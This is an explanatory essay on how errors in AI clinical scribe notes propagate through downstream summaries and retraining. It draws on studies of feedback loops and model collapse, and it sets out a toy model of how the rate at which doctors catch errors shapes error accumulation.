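AI summaries give errors a new way to spread. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) tested this on 300 hospital admissions from the MIMIC-III database. One language model added a possible diagnosis to a note, in cautious words, although nothing in the record supported it. A second model then read the whole record and summarized the patient's stay. The added diagnosis reappeared in 24.6% of summaries when it was one that often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it was one that seldom does. The usual scores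 for summary quality did not change noticeably.

Lee warned in the slides that the next AI summary "treats the error as confirmed clinical history". That rarely happened in this experiment. At most 0.6% of the summaries stated the diagnosis as confirmed, and the others that included it kept it as a possibility. But the researchers had introduced it as a possibility. "Continue tacrolimus" expresses no doubt, so a model would presumably repeat it as fact. The experiment also tested only one round of summarizing, and a diagnosis may look more certain after several.

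Rates for five other reader models ranged from 2.5% to 31.2% across both kinds of diagnosis. A clinician who reviewed 24 pairs of summaries thought only 14 of the added diagnoses were unsupported. Seven of those 14 had reappeared, and the clinician judged that five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or change the patient's care.

Liu and colleagues also filled up to half of each record with AI summaries of the patient's earlier notes. A second model summarized these records slightly less accurately than records padded with copied human text, scoring 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale. When the AI only reworded copied human notes, the rewording had no measurable effect. What the AI summaries included and left out seems to have mattered more than whether an AI wrote them. If so, a doctor who polishes the sentences in an AI scribe's draft but restores nothing it left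 out won't make the draft a better source for the next model.

### Feedback loops in clinical models

Hospitals were using predictive models before they adopted AI scribes, and researchers have studied what happens when such a model affects the data that later retrains it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that puts oxygen into the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance. The patient doesn't get ECMO and dies, which makes the prediction look correct. When developers retrain the model on recent data, it predicts an even lower chance of survival for similar patients.

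Routine monitoring may not reveal the harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* proves that a prediction model can harm a group of patients and still separate high-risk from low-risk patients as well as it did before deployment.

In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) simulated this kind of loop with a model that predicts death within 48 hours. In the worst case, every patient the model wrongly predicted would die was recorded as a death in the next year's training data. The model got worse over repeated updates, and it got worse faster when it started with more false alarms.

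Adam and colleagues also tested the effect of human correction. One model initially gave false alarms for 20% of surviving patients, but people corrected a random half of these errors. Another was set to be more cautious and gave false alarms for 10%, with no corrections. Roughly the same number of errors entered the training data at first, yet the model with human correction held up considerably better. They explain that the cautious setting removed only borderline errors, while people corrected errors of every kind. This is encouraging for human review, but doctors editing notes don't correct errors at random, since omissions are especially hard to catch.

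Estimates of the damage from retraining vary. I.M. Matters (2023) reported a simulation with 130,000 critical care admissions in which a model that predicts death lost 9 to 39% of its specificity (the share of survivors it correctly identifies) after one retraining. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, found a much smaller effect for CHARTwatch, which warns staff at a Toronto hospital when a patient may deteriorate. They reviewed 100 alerts to find out how often staff had prevented the deterioration, then simulated retraining based on that rate. Each retraining lowered a standard measure of accuracy by less than two percentage points, but the losses added up.

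CHARTwatch's problem comes from correct predictions as well as wrong ones. If an alert leads staff to save a patient, the data show an alert followed by no deterioration, which looks like a false alarm. An AI scribe doesn't have this problem, because its draft can't change what the doctor said. Its feedback loop is closer to the one Adam and colleagues simulated, in which an error enters the records and later counts as the truth.

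### Training on a model's own output

Text generators can deteriorate in another way, even if no single text contains an obvious error. When each model trains on text written by the one before it, the models represent the original data less accurately over several generations. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Rare content disappears first. Eventually, the models write a narrow range of text that is little like what people wrote.

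Chance alone can make rare content disappear. Suppose a drug reaction appears in one out of every 1,000 real notes, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 notes. The probability that none of them mentions the reaction is

(1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 37%

If that happens, a model trained only on those notes has no example of the reaction to learn from, and neither do its successors. Shumailov and colleagues identify two other causes. A model may be too simple to represent the data, or the training procedure may favour some patterns over others.

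"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" (Shumailov et al., 2024) describes an experiment in which each generation of a small language model, OPT-125m, was trained on text generated by the previous one. Performance got worse, but only slightly when each generation's training included a random 10% of the original text.

He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, trained successive models on medical text written by earlier ones. Over four generations of radiology reports, the vocabulary shrank from 12,078 words to about 200. In another test, each model described real chest X-rays but learned only from its predecessor's reports. The share of patients with a serious abnormality who were reported as having "no acute findings" rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. Physicians had to rewrite 56.8% of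 the first generation's discharge summaries to make them acceptable, and 87.6% by the later generations.

The researchers used those rewrites only to measure quality. No model trained on them, so the experiment can't show whether physicians' edits would have prevented the collapse. Each generation also learned only from its predecessor's raw output, which no sensible vendor would do, and the closest real equivalent is a collection of drafts that doctors signed without reading.

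A scribe hears a new conversation every time, but this can prevent collapse only if the notes used for training describe those conversations accurately, including the unusual details. The X-ray experiment is evidence that new inputs alone are not enough, since the model was given real X-rays throughout and still learned to call most of them normal. If a scribe leaves out a rare symptom and no doctor puts it back, a successor trained on its notes will learn to leave it out too.

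### When human correction prevents collapse

Some remedies don't involve reviewers. *Technohybridism* (2026) cites research showing that models can avoid collapse if developers add AI text to the original human data instead of replacing that data. He et al. also found that mixing real reports into the training data slowed the decline. Choosing the best AI reports for the mixture helped further, but the absolute gain was small. With 25% real data, this selection left 93 different words instead of 43.

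A scribe vendor can follow this advice by keeping notes that doctors wrote before they used scribes. But these notes will become less useful as treatments change, and some already contain years of copied text. New notes written without a scribe will also become scarcer if most doctors use one.

The theory closest to editing comes from Gillman, Freeman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training*. They add a correction between generations and describe its effect as

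corrected data = (p + γ × p*) ÷ (1 + γ)

where p is what the current model writes, p* is what the best possible model would write, and γ is the strength of the correction. Suppose 6% of notes should mention a certain symptom, but only 2% of drafts do. If γ is 0, nobody corrects anything and the figure stays at 2%. It rises to 4% if γ is 1, and to 5% if γ is 3.

A proof shows that, under certain conditions, correction keeps the models close to the best one. Each generation inherits part of its predecessor's distance from the best model, and correction divides the upper limit on that part by 1 + γ, where γ is the strength of the correction. If γ is 1, then after one generation the limit is half what it would be without correction, and after three it is an eighth. In an accompanying experiment, models generated human movements and a physics simulator corrected impossible ones. The corrected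 models still worked after 50 generations, even with as much generated data as real data, while the uncorrected ones collapsed.

Gillman and colleagues dismissed correction by hand as impractical for large datasets. But doctors who use AI scribes already correct drafts by hand as part of their work, so this theory is more relevant to edited notes than theories about raw output. Two of its assumptions fit less well. It assumes that every generation also trains on the original real data, which a vendor would have to arrange. It also assumes that correction moves everything towards the ideal by the same proportion. Doctors may correct drug doses thoroughly but omissions hardly at all, so γ could be close to zero for missing symptoms.

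Approval without editing works differently, because the reviewer can only keep or discard what the model wrote. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies models trained on output that a person or another model has accepted. The researchers started with a model trained on only 500 images of handwritten digits. After 40 rounds of retraining on filtered output, its digits looked about as good as those from a model trained on the full set of 60,000 images, whereas the digits degraded badly without filtering.

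But their mathematical analysis, of a much simpler kind of model, showed that repeated filtering eventually leads the model to whatever the verifier believes. If the verifier is biased, early gains level off and may reverse. A stricter verifier changes how quickly this happens but not where the model ends up. If doctors generally sign notes that omit the symptoms a patient denied, years of approvals will train scribes to omit them, however firmly the doctors reject other faults.

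Narrow selection can also cause collapse. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) found that models lose diversity when organisations with little data of their own select AI text by how well it matches that data. A vendor that trained a separate scribe for each small clinic would face this risk, since a scribe could lose the ability to describe a rare disease that its clinic has never seen. According to *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026), if models learn from each other's output, stronger human selection for one of them doesn't necessarily bring it closer to what its users want.

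*SynthSentry* (2026) points out that most remedies assume the developer controls the training loop, knows which model wrote the text, or has labels for what is correct. A vendor with its own drafts and edit logs meets at least the first two conditions. A university that trains a model on a hospital's old notes ten years from now may meet none of them, unless the hospital has kept a provenance record. Without that record, the university couldn't distinguish a note that a doctor wrote from an AI draft that she signed in five seconds.

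### A toy model of inherited errors

A toy model can show how much the reviewers' catch rate matters over several generations. It is a simplification, not an estimate for any real scribe. Suppose each new model makes errors of its own in 5% of drafts. It also repeats every error that reviewers left in the previous model's final texts. If e is the share of drafts with an error and c is the share of errors that reviewers catch, then

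next e = 5% + (1 − c) × e

The rate stops rising when the next e equals the current one, which happens at

e = 5% ÷ c

| Catch rate | Drafts with an error: 1st generation | 2nd | 3rd | 5th | Eventually | Final texts with an error, eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5.0% | 7.0% | 7.8% | 8.2% | 8.3% | 3.3% |
| 30% | 5.0% | 8.5% | 11.0% | 13.9% | 16.7% | 11.7% |

Halving the catch rate from 60% to 30% doubles the eventual error rate in drafts but makes the rate in final texts 3.5 times as high, because reviewers see twice as many errors and miss a larger share of them. A 30% catch rate is plausible, since the physicians in Biro's simulation caught only about a third of the faulty drafts.

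The average catch rate can also be misleading. Suppose half of the new errors are wrong doses, of which reviewers catch 90%, and half are omissions, of which they catch 10%. The average is 50%, which would suggest an eventual error rate of 10%. But the two kinds of error accumulate separately:

2.5% ÷ 0.9 + 2.5% ÷ 0.1 ≈ 27.8%

About nine-tenths of those errors would be omissions. The reviewers' overall catch rate would have fallen from 50% to 18%, even though they were checking as well as before. Reaching 18% would take many generations, but the rate would already be about 19% after ten.

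The toy model is too pessimistic in some ways. A model may not repeat a random slip in a single note, and is more likely to learn mistakes that follow a pattern. Developers can also train on texts other than edited drafts. If half of the training texts came from an error-free source, the eventual error rate at a 30% catch rate would fall from 16.7% to 7.7%. Better models should also make fewer new errors, and halving the 5% rate of new errors would halve every figure in the table.

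It is too optimistic to assume that the catch rate won't fall as reviewers become complacent. They would have little chance of noticing the growing error rate, because the errors that accumulate are the ones they already miss.
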